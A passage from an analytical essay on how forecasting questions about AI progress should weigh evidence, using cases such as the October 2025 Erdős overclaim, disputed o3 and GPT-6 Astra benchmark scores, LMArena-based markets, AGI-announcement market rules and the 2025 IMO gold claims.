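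A demo can mislead through omission as well as editing. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Other models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day of the demo. Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for independent testing. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but viewers who didn't know about the arrangement would have trusted the score more than they should have.

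A rule could guard against both problems by requiring a demonstration in which outsiders choose the inputs and see the whole run. Few companies would mind doing this for a chatbot they are about to release anyway, but it is a much bigger request for a robot.

### The Erdős claims of October 2025

An announcement can also give a false description of correct outputs. Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them at erdosproblems.com, which labels each one roughly as "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025, it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

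One evening that month Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Sawhney put the problem to ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. On October 12 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described this correctly on X, writing that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" the problem by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier.

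Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, to try GPT-5 on every problem the site labelled open. They gave it a link to each problem or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the label. It found solutions to ten, including Problem 339. Sellke's announcement was still accurate because it referred to problems "listed as open", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts.

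On Friday, October 17, Bubeck described the results in terms that many readers took to mean GPT-5 had devised the solutions itself. Marcus noted in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people viewed the post. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had all been open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found the papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. By Monday Weil's post was gone and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim had apologised, as Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reported. The Decoder was particularly critical of Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5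 had done and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". (A student who finds a solution may have worked it out or looked it up.)

A month later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) published a careful account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which described the ten solutions as already in the literature. Finding them was still impressive. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settled Problem 515 mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem.

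Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether an AI would solve an open Erdős problem before 2026, and had accepted credible technical announcements as evidence. On October 17 the resolver would have had a post by an OpenAI researcher and ten public solutions. If a post on X counts as a blog post, this meets Parallel's definition, and the resolver would have answered Yes on evidence that didn't support it. The informative evidence was the solutions' publication dates. Checking the mathematics wouldn't have helped, because the solutions were correct, and correct solutions were about as likely if GPT-5 had looked them up as if it had invented them (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

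### Honest mistakes about what is new

Careless wording explains only some errors of this kind. Bubeck and colleagues include a story from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes. After several faulty attempts, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as Alon's. GPT-5's output hadn't cited the source. When someone put the question to GPT-5 Pro afresh, its answer cited Alon's paper.

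On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted an AI proof of Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine quotes Barreto asking other users to search the literature more carefully, as "someone who has fallen for this twice now". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, which AI also seemed to have solved, turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's Olympiad team.

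Experts who set the problems can miss old solutions too. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a test of AI on ten problems whose solutions they had not yet published. They had checked that language models couldn't already produce the answers. But Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, had overlooked a partial proof that was once on his own website, and contestants soon found an archived copy.

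Google ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site labelled open, and reported progress on 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four new and nine old. By either count, a resolver who took the label "open" at face value would have been wrong about most of the 13.

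A claim that something is new therefore needs a literature search by someone other than the person announcing it. Bloom, Tao and others began posting searches that found no solution on the website, and Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Another safeguard is to compare a model's knowledge cutoff with the date when a problem was still listed as open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 problems that were open in August 2026. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. None of the models Epoch had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, so none could have memorised a solution that appeared after the list began. A model could still have memorised an older solution that everyone had forgotten.

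Epoch AI gives the model and date for its own attempts, and sometimes links to the proof and the full transcript. Resolvers usually get much less. Epoch AI complains that the most impressive results on Erdős problems have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. A transcript would have exposed the October 2025 misunderstanding immediately, because it would have shown the model searching for papers.

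### What arXiv checks

The Dictionary is right not to accept a preprint on its own. ArXiv's moderators, who are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects, check that a submission is on topic, follows scholarly conventions and is of some interest to researchers. They can reject papers that seem unoriginal or fraudulent. But moderation isn't peer review, and moderators don't rerun experiments or check proofs line by line. The Decoder notes that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks.

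AI has made even this light screening difficult. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions in three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

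On October 1, 2026, arXiv responded by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. If the cap eventually works, it may give moderators more time per paper, but it does not directly test whether papers are right.

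The same goes for a penalty that arXiv announced in May 2026. Authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper face a one-year ban, and must then publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return. Maruccia gives the chatbot phrase "here is a summary" as one such sign. A false claim in a well-edited paper won't trigger the ban.

A paper's length can be a misleading sign of effort. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post documents of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, in which AI generated, checked and wrote up the proof. A resolver who only asks whether outputs exist will accept such a document. At least one competent reader, or a program that checks proofs mechanically, has to confirm that the argument works.

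### Should peer review be enough on its own?

Parallel lets a paper in a well-known journal count with no other evidence. The best reason is that referees usually know far more about the subject than the resolver does and have weeks to read the paper. A resolver who has 15 minutes and overrules them because the paper has no demo is unlikely to improve on their judgement. Some labs also have good reasons not to release a system, such as the risk that it would help people break into computers, and a rule that always required a demo would exclude their work.

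Parallel also lists as a non-example a paper in a pay-to-publish journal with minimal review and no working code or sample outputs. Such a paper presumably qualifies if it does have them, but the definition doesn't clearly cover it unless the resolver treats it as a preprint.

Reviewers are less consistent than this trust suggests. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees without telling either what the other had decided. The committees disagreed about 43 of the papers, or 26%. Each aimed to accept about 22.5% of submissions. If both had chosen at random at that rate, the expected disagreement would have been

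2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%

The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin. The acceptance rate was 22.5%, and about 13% of all papers were accepted by a given committee but rejected by the other, so each committee rejected most of the papers the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

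These figures measure disagreement about whether to accept a paper, and reviewers may reject a correct paper because they find it uninteresting. A resolver can't learn from them how many accepted papers are wrong. But they do show that acceptance depends partly on chance, and authors can resubmit a rejected paper. If a flawed paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference, each decision is independent, and the authors fix nothing between submissions, it has a 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, chance of getting into at least one of four conferences.

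Requiring peer review also causes delay. NeurIPS takes about four months to decide on a paper, and leading mathematics journals often take more than a year. In February 2026 no major mathematics journal had yet published a peer-reviewed proof that credited a language model, according to Scientific American, although mathematicians already agreed that AI had produced at least two original proofs of minor Erdős problems with little human help. If a forecasting question about such proofs had accepted only journal papers, it would have resolved to No or stayed unresolved for months, depending on its wording.

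The unit distance proof shows how much faster expert review can be outside a journal. The nine mathematicians' companion paper came out with the announcement. In it Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the proof paper "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. OpenAI arranged the release, so the mathematicians were less independent than a journal's referees. But they signed their opinions, which referees almost never do, and anyone could check those opinions against the proof.

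Whether peer review should suffice depends mostly on the kind of claim. A referee can check a mathematical paper by reading it closely, because the evidence is in the paper, but a paper about a cooking robot only describes the evidence, and the referee has to trust the authors about what happened in the kitchen. For claims about how a system performs, it would be better to replace J in the formula with J ∧ (O ∨ M), so that a journal paper also needs outputs, a demo or independent reporting. Most researchers with sound papers could easily meet that requirement, and those who can't release their system could let an outside expert test it in private and report the result.

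## Whether a question asks about an event, an announcement or a published score

Suppose a lab claims in a blog post that its robot cooked dinner, but releases no outputs to support the claim. A resolver can treat the post as excellent evidence if the question asks whether the lab announced the result, but only as weak evidence if it asks whether the robot cooked dinner.

An *event question* asks whether something happened, and documents matter only as evidence of it. An *announcement question* asks whether a named party said something, true or not. A *named-source question* depends on what one specified page, leaderboard or body reports.

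| Type | Example | Evidence that suits it | Effect of a bare company statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Will AGI exist before 2031? | Tests by outsiders, independent reporting, outputs that anyone can check | Not enough |
| Announcement | Will OpenAI announce before 2031 that it has built AGI? | The statement itself, or a reliable report that OpenAI made it | Settles the question |
| Named source | Will an OpenAI model lead a certain leaderboard on December 31? | The leaderboard on that day | None |

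The two "the company says" articles about the robot can't settle the event question because they only relay a claim, but they are the evidence a resolver needs for an announcement question. The resolver could still be misled by a forged screenshot, a hacked account or a misquotation. An announcement question resolves the same way even if the claim is false or the speaker later retracts it. Kevin Weil deleted his post about GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems within days, but a question on whether an OpenAI executive would make such a claim would still have resolved to Yes.

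### Metaculus' true-answer default

A question's type isn't always obvious. Metaculus' checklist for approving questions contrasts two that each name an organisation. "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about the behaviour of the World Health Organization. "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about the temperature, and NASA is just a convenient place to look it up. But a question that uses the words "according to" can also track the source, and Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the example of a question about electoral votes "according to the Electoral College".

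Metaculus assumes that a question tracks the "true answer" unless its author specifically says otherwise. If Metaculus administrators judge a source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent. An author can opt out by writing that the question tracks one source's publications "regardless of publications by other sources", or that it resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears.

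Administrators have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as "inadequate". Suppose a question asks whether a robot will cook the meal "according to the lab's website". By default this is an event question, so an administrator who distrusts the website can look elsewhere. A forecaster who treated it as an announcement question would mistakenly predict how readily the lab would claim success, instead of whether the robot would cook the meal.

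Metaculus also advises authors to avoid questions that depend on someone saying particular words. One of its examples is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. People pressed to make a statement they don't want to make tend to choose vague or softened words. Metaculus has found that broad criteria don't help much, and these questions often end in polarised debates. If an author can't tie a question to concrete actions or information, Metaculus suggests dropping it.

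Formal or well-defined terms are an exception. The World Health Organization has a procedure for declaring a "Public Health Emergency of International Concern", so Metaculus could resolve a question about the next declaration to July 23, 2022 without interpreting anyone's tone. No comparable procedure exists for declaring AGI, and Metaculus' questions on general AI mostly depend on specified tests instead.

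### Markets on a company declaring AGI

Polymarket opened a prediction market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by December 31, 2026, and Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* reproduces the rules. The market resolves to Yes if OpenAI, or an "official representative" speaking for it, announces that it "has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)". The primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, though "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". The rules don't define AGI, and they don't need to, because the question is about an announcement and OpenAI can use whatever definition it likes.

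Kalshi's market on any company achieving AGI is stricter about wording. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing of the market in a cryptocurrency wallet, gives the full rules. Before January 1, 2031, a company must officially announce "that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The announcement must "explicitly state" this, but it can use "attained", "reached" or "developed" instead of "achieved". Descriptions of a system as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" don't qualify. Kalshi verifies the outcome from a list of 21 sources, including Reuters, Axios, Fox Business and the company itself.

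An older Kalshi market covers only OpenAI. Its rule, as shown in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, is one sentence about whether OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, followed by "Outcome verified from OpenAI."

Both titles contain the word "achieve", but both rules are about announcements. Metaculus' checklist warns against headlines that make a stronger claim than the criteria, and these titles make a much stronger one. Solflare's undated listing of the any-company market put the chance at 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031, and a casual reader would surely take those as the odds that AGI will exist. Kalshi had a more accurate title available, since the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), the regulator's record, lists a Kalshi contract as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

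### "Welcome to the AGI era"

These rules are hard to apply to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

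The quoted remarks should fall short under Kalshi's any-company rule because none of them is an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI, and the company's official documents contain no such statement. A resolver still has to check Brockman's own words, because Fried's summary contains "reached", one of Kalshi's four accepted verbs, and a trader could mistake her paraphrase of a personal belief for a company announcement.

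Polymarket's rule is harder to apply. Holders of Yes shares could argue that a president speaking at his own company's briefing is an official representative, and that "we're there" answered a question about AGI. Holders of No shares could reply that "for me personally" means he wasn't speaking for OpenAI. The second argument seems better but not overwhelming, and a vote could go either way.

A slightly different rule would have favoured Yes. The Manifold market *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* (2025), which resolved to No the day after GPT-5 came out, accepted "statements from key executives" as well as press releases and blog posts. If a market on Astra used that wording, people wouldn't have to decide in what capacity Brockman was speaking, though they could still argue about whether he was talking about Astra.

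Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported on September 8 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Kalshi's rule requires a company to announce that it has itself achieved AGI. Huang's declaration doesn't count, even though the outlet is on Kalshi's list, because he was talking about OpenAI's model, Astra. He also wasn't a neutral judge, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

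Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported Brockman's response that the AGI era was now beginning, whether people dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one". This is a clear example of the softened wording that Metaculus warns about. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". His objection is serious for a question about whether AGI exists, but irrelevant to one about whether somebody announced it.

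### Three ways for a question to go wrong

In 2019, alongside the Dictionary, Parallel published a database of 76 questions about AI progress and a list of ways such questions fail. Three of these failures concern evidence: underspecification, spurious resolution and trivial pathways.

*Underspecification* means that the criteria don't cover something that could well happen. In Parallel's example, a question resolves to Yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The article might find this for business meetings but the reverse for most other speech, and the resolver then couldn't determine the answer even with a reliable source. Polymarket's AGI rule has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover an executive's personal opinion.

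*Spurious resolution* occurs when something satisfies a question's criteria as written but misses their purpose. For example, the imagined takeover of General Motors might count as nationalising an AI lab. Similarly, a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have met the criteria of a question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea.

Kalshi seems to have anticipated this danger. In its any-company market, a private company counts only if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed news sources have covered its finances or profile, so a hobbyist can't settle the market by registering a firm and declaring AGI. However, the rules count "any publicly traded company" without that condition. Read literally, they mean a tiny listed firm that nobody takes seriously could settle the market with a press release.

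A *trivial pathway* is an unrelated cause that determines most of the outcome. Parallel considered asking when an AI without hardcoded knowledge would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Few researchers were interested in the yearly competition, so the answer depended mainly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try, and forecasters would learn little about what makes the game hard.

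OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could have led it to announce AGI for reasons unrelated to how capable its models were. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would have ended once it reached AGI, so a forecaster had to consider how an announcement would affect the relationship between the companies. On April 27, 2026, they amended the deal so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Tech Trenches. At the September briefing, Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The amendment left OpenAI with less to gain or lose from an announcement, regardless of its models' capabilities.

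Parallel tried to keep the answer to its question on high-school mathematics from depending on whether anyone had bothered to build a capable model. The question would resolve Yes if there was a credible report that a neural network had scored at least 70%, or if a council of experts judged that a competent lab could very probably (95%) build such a model if it tried. The second condition removes that dependence, but it relies on opinion about a hypothetical result instead of an observable one.

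### Dafoe's test for an accurate indicator

Parallel borrowed its standard for avoiding trivial pathways from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who wrote an influential research agenda on AI governance. Let E be the important event, or its near occurrence, and let Y mean that the target in the question has been reached. For an accurate indicator,

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

In words, the target is almost always reached if the event happens and almost never reached if it doesn't.

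In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Let E be OpenAI building such a system before some deadline, and Y be OpenAI announcing AGI by then. The company might build one and keep quiet, perhaps to avoid alarming regulators, or it might announce AGI on the strength of a looser definition. With made-up figures, suppose P(E) is 20%, P(Y | E) is 60%, and the chance of an announcement without the real thing is 15%. Then

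P(Y) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 24%

P(E | Y) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

A market price of 24 cents would look like a decent estimate of the 20% chance of AGI, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the announcement came, there would be about a 50% chance that OpenAI had built what its charter describes.

If both of Dafoe's probabilities were 98% and E had a prior probability of 20%, an announcement would make E about 92% likely. With a prior of 2%, it would make E only 50% likely, because false alarms would be as common as real cases. "Near 1" therefore has to mean closer to 1 for less probable events.

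Event questions can fail the test too. Someone who asks about the robot's dinner probably wants to know whether robots can cook reliably in strangers' homes. Let E be that they can, and let Y be one successful meal. A robot that succeeds in only 2% of attempts has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of at least one success in 200 attempts. If the lab films a success and every outside check confirms it, the question correctly resolves to Yes even though the robot can't cook reliably.

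A better target would be at least eight successes in ten attempts that the lab announces beforehand. If the attempts are independent, a robot with a 95% success rate meets this target about 99% of the time, while the 2% robot has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance. This improves the question more than any change to its evidence rule could, because the evidence for the single dinner was not the problem.

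### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

A benchmark score leaves less room for argument than "AGI" does, but it can still be disputed because it depends on the version of the model, how it was run and the set of problems used.

When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, from a run that used a lot of computing power. Epoch AI tested the model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

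Epoch AI suggested several explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal *scaffold* (the software around a model that lets it use tools and make repeated attempts) or let the model compute for longer. The problems may also have differed, since the November 2024 version had 180 and the version Epoch AI used had 290. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because a gap of 15 percentage points would be about four standard errors if both sets were random draws from one pool of problems.

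The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a different benchmark, had tested the December version. It said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every available version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI staff confirmed that they had optimised the public model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, achieved with less computing power, that roughly matched Epoch AI's later figure. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have invented its results, but the higher score that people remembered came from a system they couldn't use.

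| Question about o3 on FrontierMath | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI report a score above 20% before 2025? | Announcement | Yes |
| Will Epoch AI measure a score above 20% for the model released in April 2025? | Named source | No |
| Can o3 solve more than 20% of the problems? | Event | Depends on the version, the computing power and the problems |

Most people who ask about a score want the answer in the bottom row. To make the question resolvable, its writer has to specify whether the model must be public, who runs the test, and how much computing power is allowed.

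### How developers report scores in 2026

The GPT-6 Astra launch shows that configuration still affects scores, though readers are now more likely to find out about it. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's current benchmark, places an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Astra's headline score was 99.9%, but the same model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test.

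Business Standard attributes the difference to memory. The higher score came from a custom setup called a "provider adapter", which let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard test removes that reasoning after every move to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers couldn't use the adapter.

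Both scores are valid. Human players remember their last move, so the adapter is arguably the fairer test of what Astra can do, while the standard test is better for comparing it with a competitor. A question that asks only whether an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 is underspecified, and a question writer who has read about o3 should anticipate this ambiguity. The foundation cautioned that even a nearly perfect score doesn't prove AGI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

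Developers also choose which scores to publish. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest section. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials contained no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, although GDPval is closer than a mathematics exam to the charter's definition of AGI. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. But the figures developers publish will tend to be flattering, so if a question accepts them as evidence, a forecaster should allow for unpublished results.

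### "Best AI" markets and the LMArena leaderboard

Some markets settle solely on what one web page shows. On LMArena, formerly the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that Kalshi uses LMArena's leaderboard to settle its market on the best AI at the end of 2026. By August 14, traders had exchanged more than $8.7 million in that market, and Anthropic's Claude was the favourite at about 66%.

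LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. On an Elo-like scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the votes between them. A lead of 10 points means 51.4%, and it would take roughly 4,800 direct votes to put such a lead two standard errors away from a tie. A market can therefore pay out in full on "best AI" when voters can barely tell the top two apart.

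An undated set of contract terms from Kalshi shows how much detail a question needs even when it names its source. The terms specify the overall ranking, the column marked "UB" (for "upper bound"), and a check at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time each day. In that column, a model's rank is one plus the number of statistically better models, so several models can share first place. The terms also exclude revisions the site makes after the contract expires. Metaculus' default is nearly the opposite, since administrators may replace a source they find inadequate.

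*Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (Hindustan Times, 2025), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, describes how the day trader Foster McCoy profited from other people's misreading of an online ranking in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. The ranking seemed to favour GPT-5, but McCoy noticed the mistake and bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be the month's best AI. He bought at about 40 cents a share and sold at 87 cents when others came to agree with him. The story reports winnings of $10,000, but at those prices his shares would have sold for about $9,800, a profit of about $5,300.

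It's unclear from the story what the mistake was, but it may have involved *style control*, an LMArena setting that adjusts the scores for features such as an answer's length and formatting, which can win votes without making the answer more useful. Changing the setting can reorder the leading models, so a trader who looks at the default ranking may back the wrong company if the market uses the other ranking. McCoy had to read the page as the rules required before everyone else did, but he didn't need an opinion on which model was better.

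### Meta's Llama 4 entry

A leaderboard can also be clear but list a different version of a model from the one released. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the leaderboard entry was an "experimental" version that Meta had optimised for conversation, and the public couldn't download it.

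Meta had disclosed this in its launch materials, though not prominently. Researchers soon noticed that the experimental version behaved differently from the downloadable one, giving long, chatty answers full of emojis. In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and changed its policies. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

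The experimental version never reached first place, so it didn't decide any market on the top model. If it had reached first place, a rule like Kalshi's would have paid out on Meta, and a correction after expiration wouldn't have changed the payout. A Metaculus administrator following the true-answer default could have judged the ranking inadequate and looked for another source, but forecasters who had correctly predicted the leaderboard could then reasonably have complained.

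### What a named source gains and loses

Naming a source, such as a leaderboard, avoids some of the problems seen in the AGI markets. A resolver can read the leaderboard in a minute without judging a newspaper's reputation or a president's tone, and traders on both sides can see the same number. A careful question writer can prevent some of the remaining disputes, such as those about ties or settings.

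The drawback of a published score is that it can be less relevant to what forecasters want to know. Visitors to LMArena vote on which answer they like, and they mostly judge short conversations, which are little evidence of whether a model can finish a day's work in software or find a new proof. The leaderboard is close to ideal for a question about which chatbot people prefer. It is a much weaker indicator, in Dafoe's sense, for a question titled "best AI", because a company can do the best research and still lose the vote, or win it by tuning a model to please voters.

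Parallel noted in 2019 that the top score on a benchmark tends to overstate progress, because selecting the top system also selects for a close fit to the benchmark. It acknowledged having no good default remedy. Requiring a lead on two of three independently run benchmarks would make gaming harder, but the question would then depend on three sources that could close down or change their methods.

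A question writer who wants to keep the leaderboard can at least address its known problems. The question could use LMArena's ranking on a stated date, with a stated setting and a tie-break rule. It could also say that if the ranked entry differs from the publicly available model, the public version's first score counts instead. For Llama 4 Maverick, that clause would have changed the result from second place to 32nd, after a wait of about a week.

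## One Olympiad result under different resolution rules

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a nearly controlled comparison of evidence rules, because several forecasting questions with different wording covered whether an AI would win gold. Contestants face six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of exactly 35, but the questions did not all resolve the same way.

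### Two scores of 35

On Saturday, July 19, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025) recorded the post the same day in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei wrote that the model had worked under the students' rules, without tools or internet access, and that three former IMO medalists had marked each proof separately and then agreed on the scores. OpenAI published the proofs of Problems 1 to 5 but kept the model private, and said it wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for several months.

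Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The post reported that IMO coordinators had marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. It linked to the proofs and quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. It also disclosed some of the model's preparation, including a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and "general hints and tips" for the IMO. Like OpenAI's model, Gemini failed only on Problem 6.

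The order of the announcements caused a dispute. Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had waited because the IMO's board wanted experts to verify the results and the students to be recognized before any company announced its own. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, wrote that the cooperating companies had agreed to hold their results until at least July 28. OpenAI wasn't part of that arrangement. Its researcher Noam Brown said that the IMO had invited OpenAI only to a contest in the proof-checking language Lean, and that OpenAI had declined the invitation. He also said that a board member later asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. The timing matters to a resolver because from Saturday to Monday the only public evidence of a gold was OpenAI's marking of its own work.

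A single lost point would have turned either gold into silver, so it mattered who did the marking. Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reported that a DeepMind researcher and a former chief technology officer of OpenAI had both questioned OpenAI's claim. According to a note at the end of DeepMind's post, the IMO's official marking confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but didn't cover the system, the processes or the underlying model.

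The coordinators therefore vouched for the part of the result that outsiders could check anyway by reading the proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published on August 7, found no logical gap in either lab's five solutions, although it called the style of OpenAI's solutions "oddly telegraphic". OpenAI's self-assigned score seems to have been right. It remained uncertain how either lab's model had produced its proofs.

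Terence Tao explained why that matters by imagining changes to the students' exam. A team leader might give the students several days per problem, let them work together, and submit only their best answer, or quietly withdraw the team if no answer was good enough. Students who can't be sure of a bronze under normal conditions might then reliably reach gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest.

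### The Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts

The best-known of the questions began as a disagreement between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in November 2021. They were looking for a prediction that would separate their views on how AI will develop. Christiano described the resulting bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an AI at most an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

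Christiano thought a gold would be fairly significant evidence, enough to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He also worked out how much credit each man should get, measured in bits:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano if none did

A Manifold market on the forecasts would resolve to Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. That could have left traders guessing at two people's standards, but before the contest Christiano posted his own in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede after "a credible public announcement" that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold. His conditions included these:

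- A company could mark its own model's proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible to him.
- The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If nobody would say how long it ran, and it seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing, he would assume it had taken longer.
- The company had to settle on a system before seeing the problems. It couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report whichever one won.
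- If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would presume that nobody had adjusted the system after a failure, unless there were clear signs of it.

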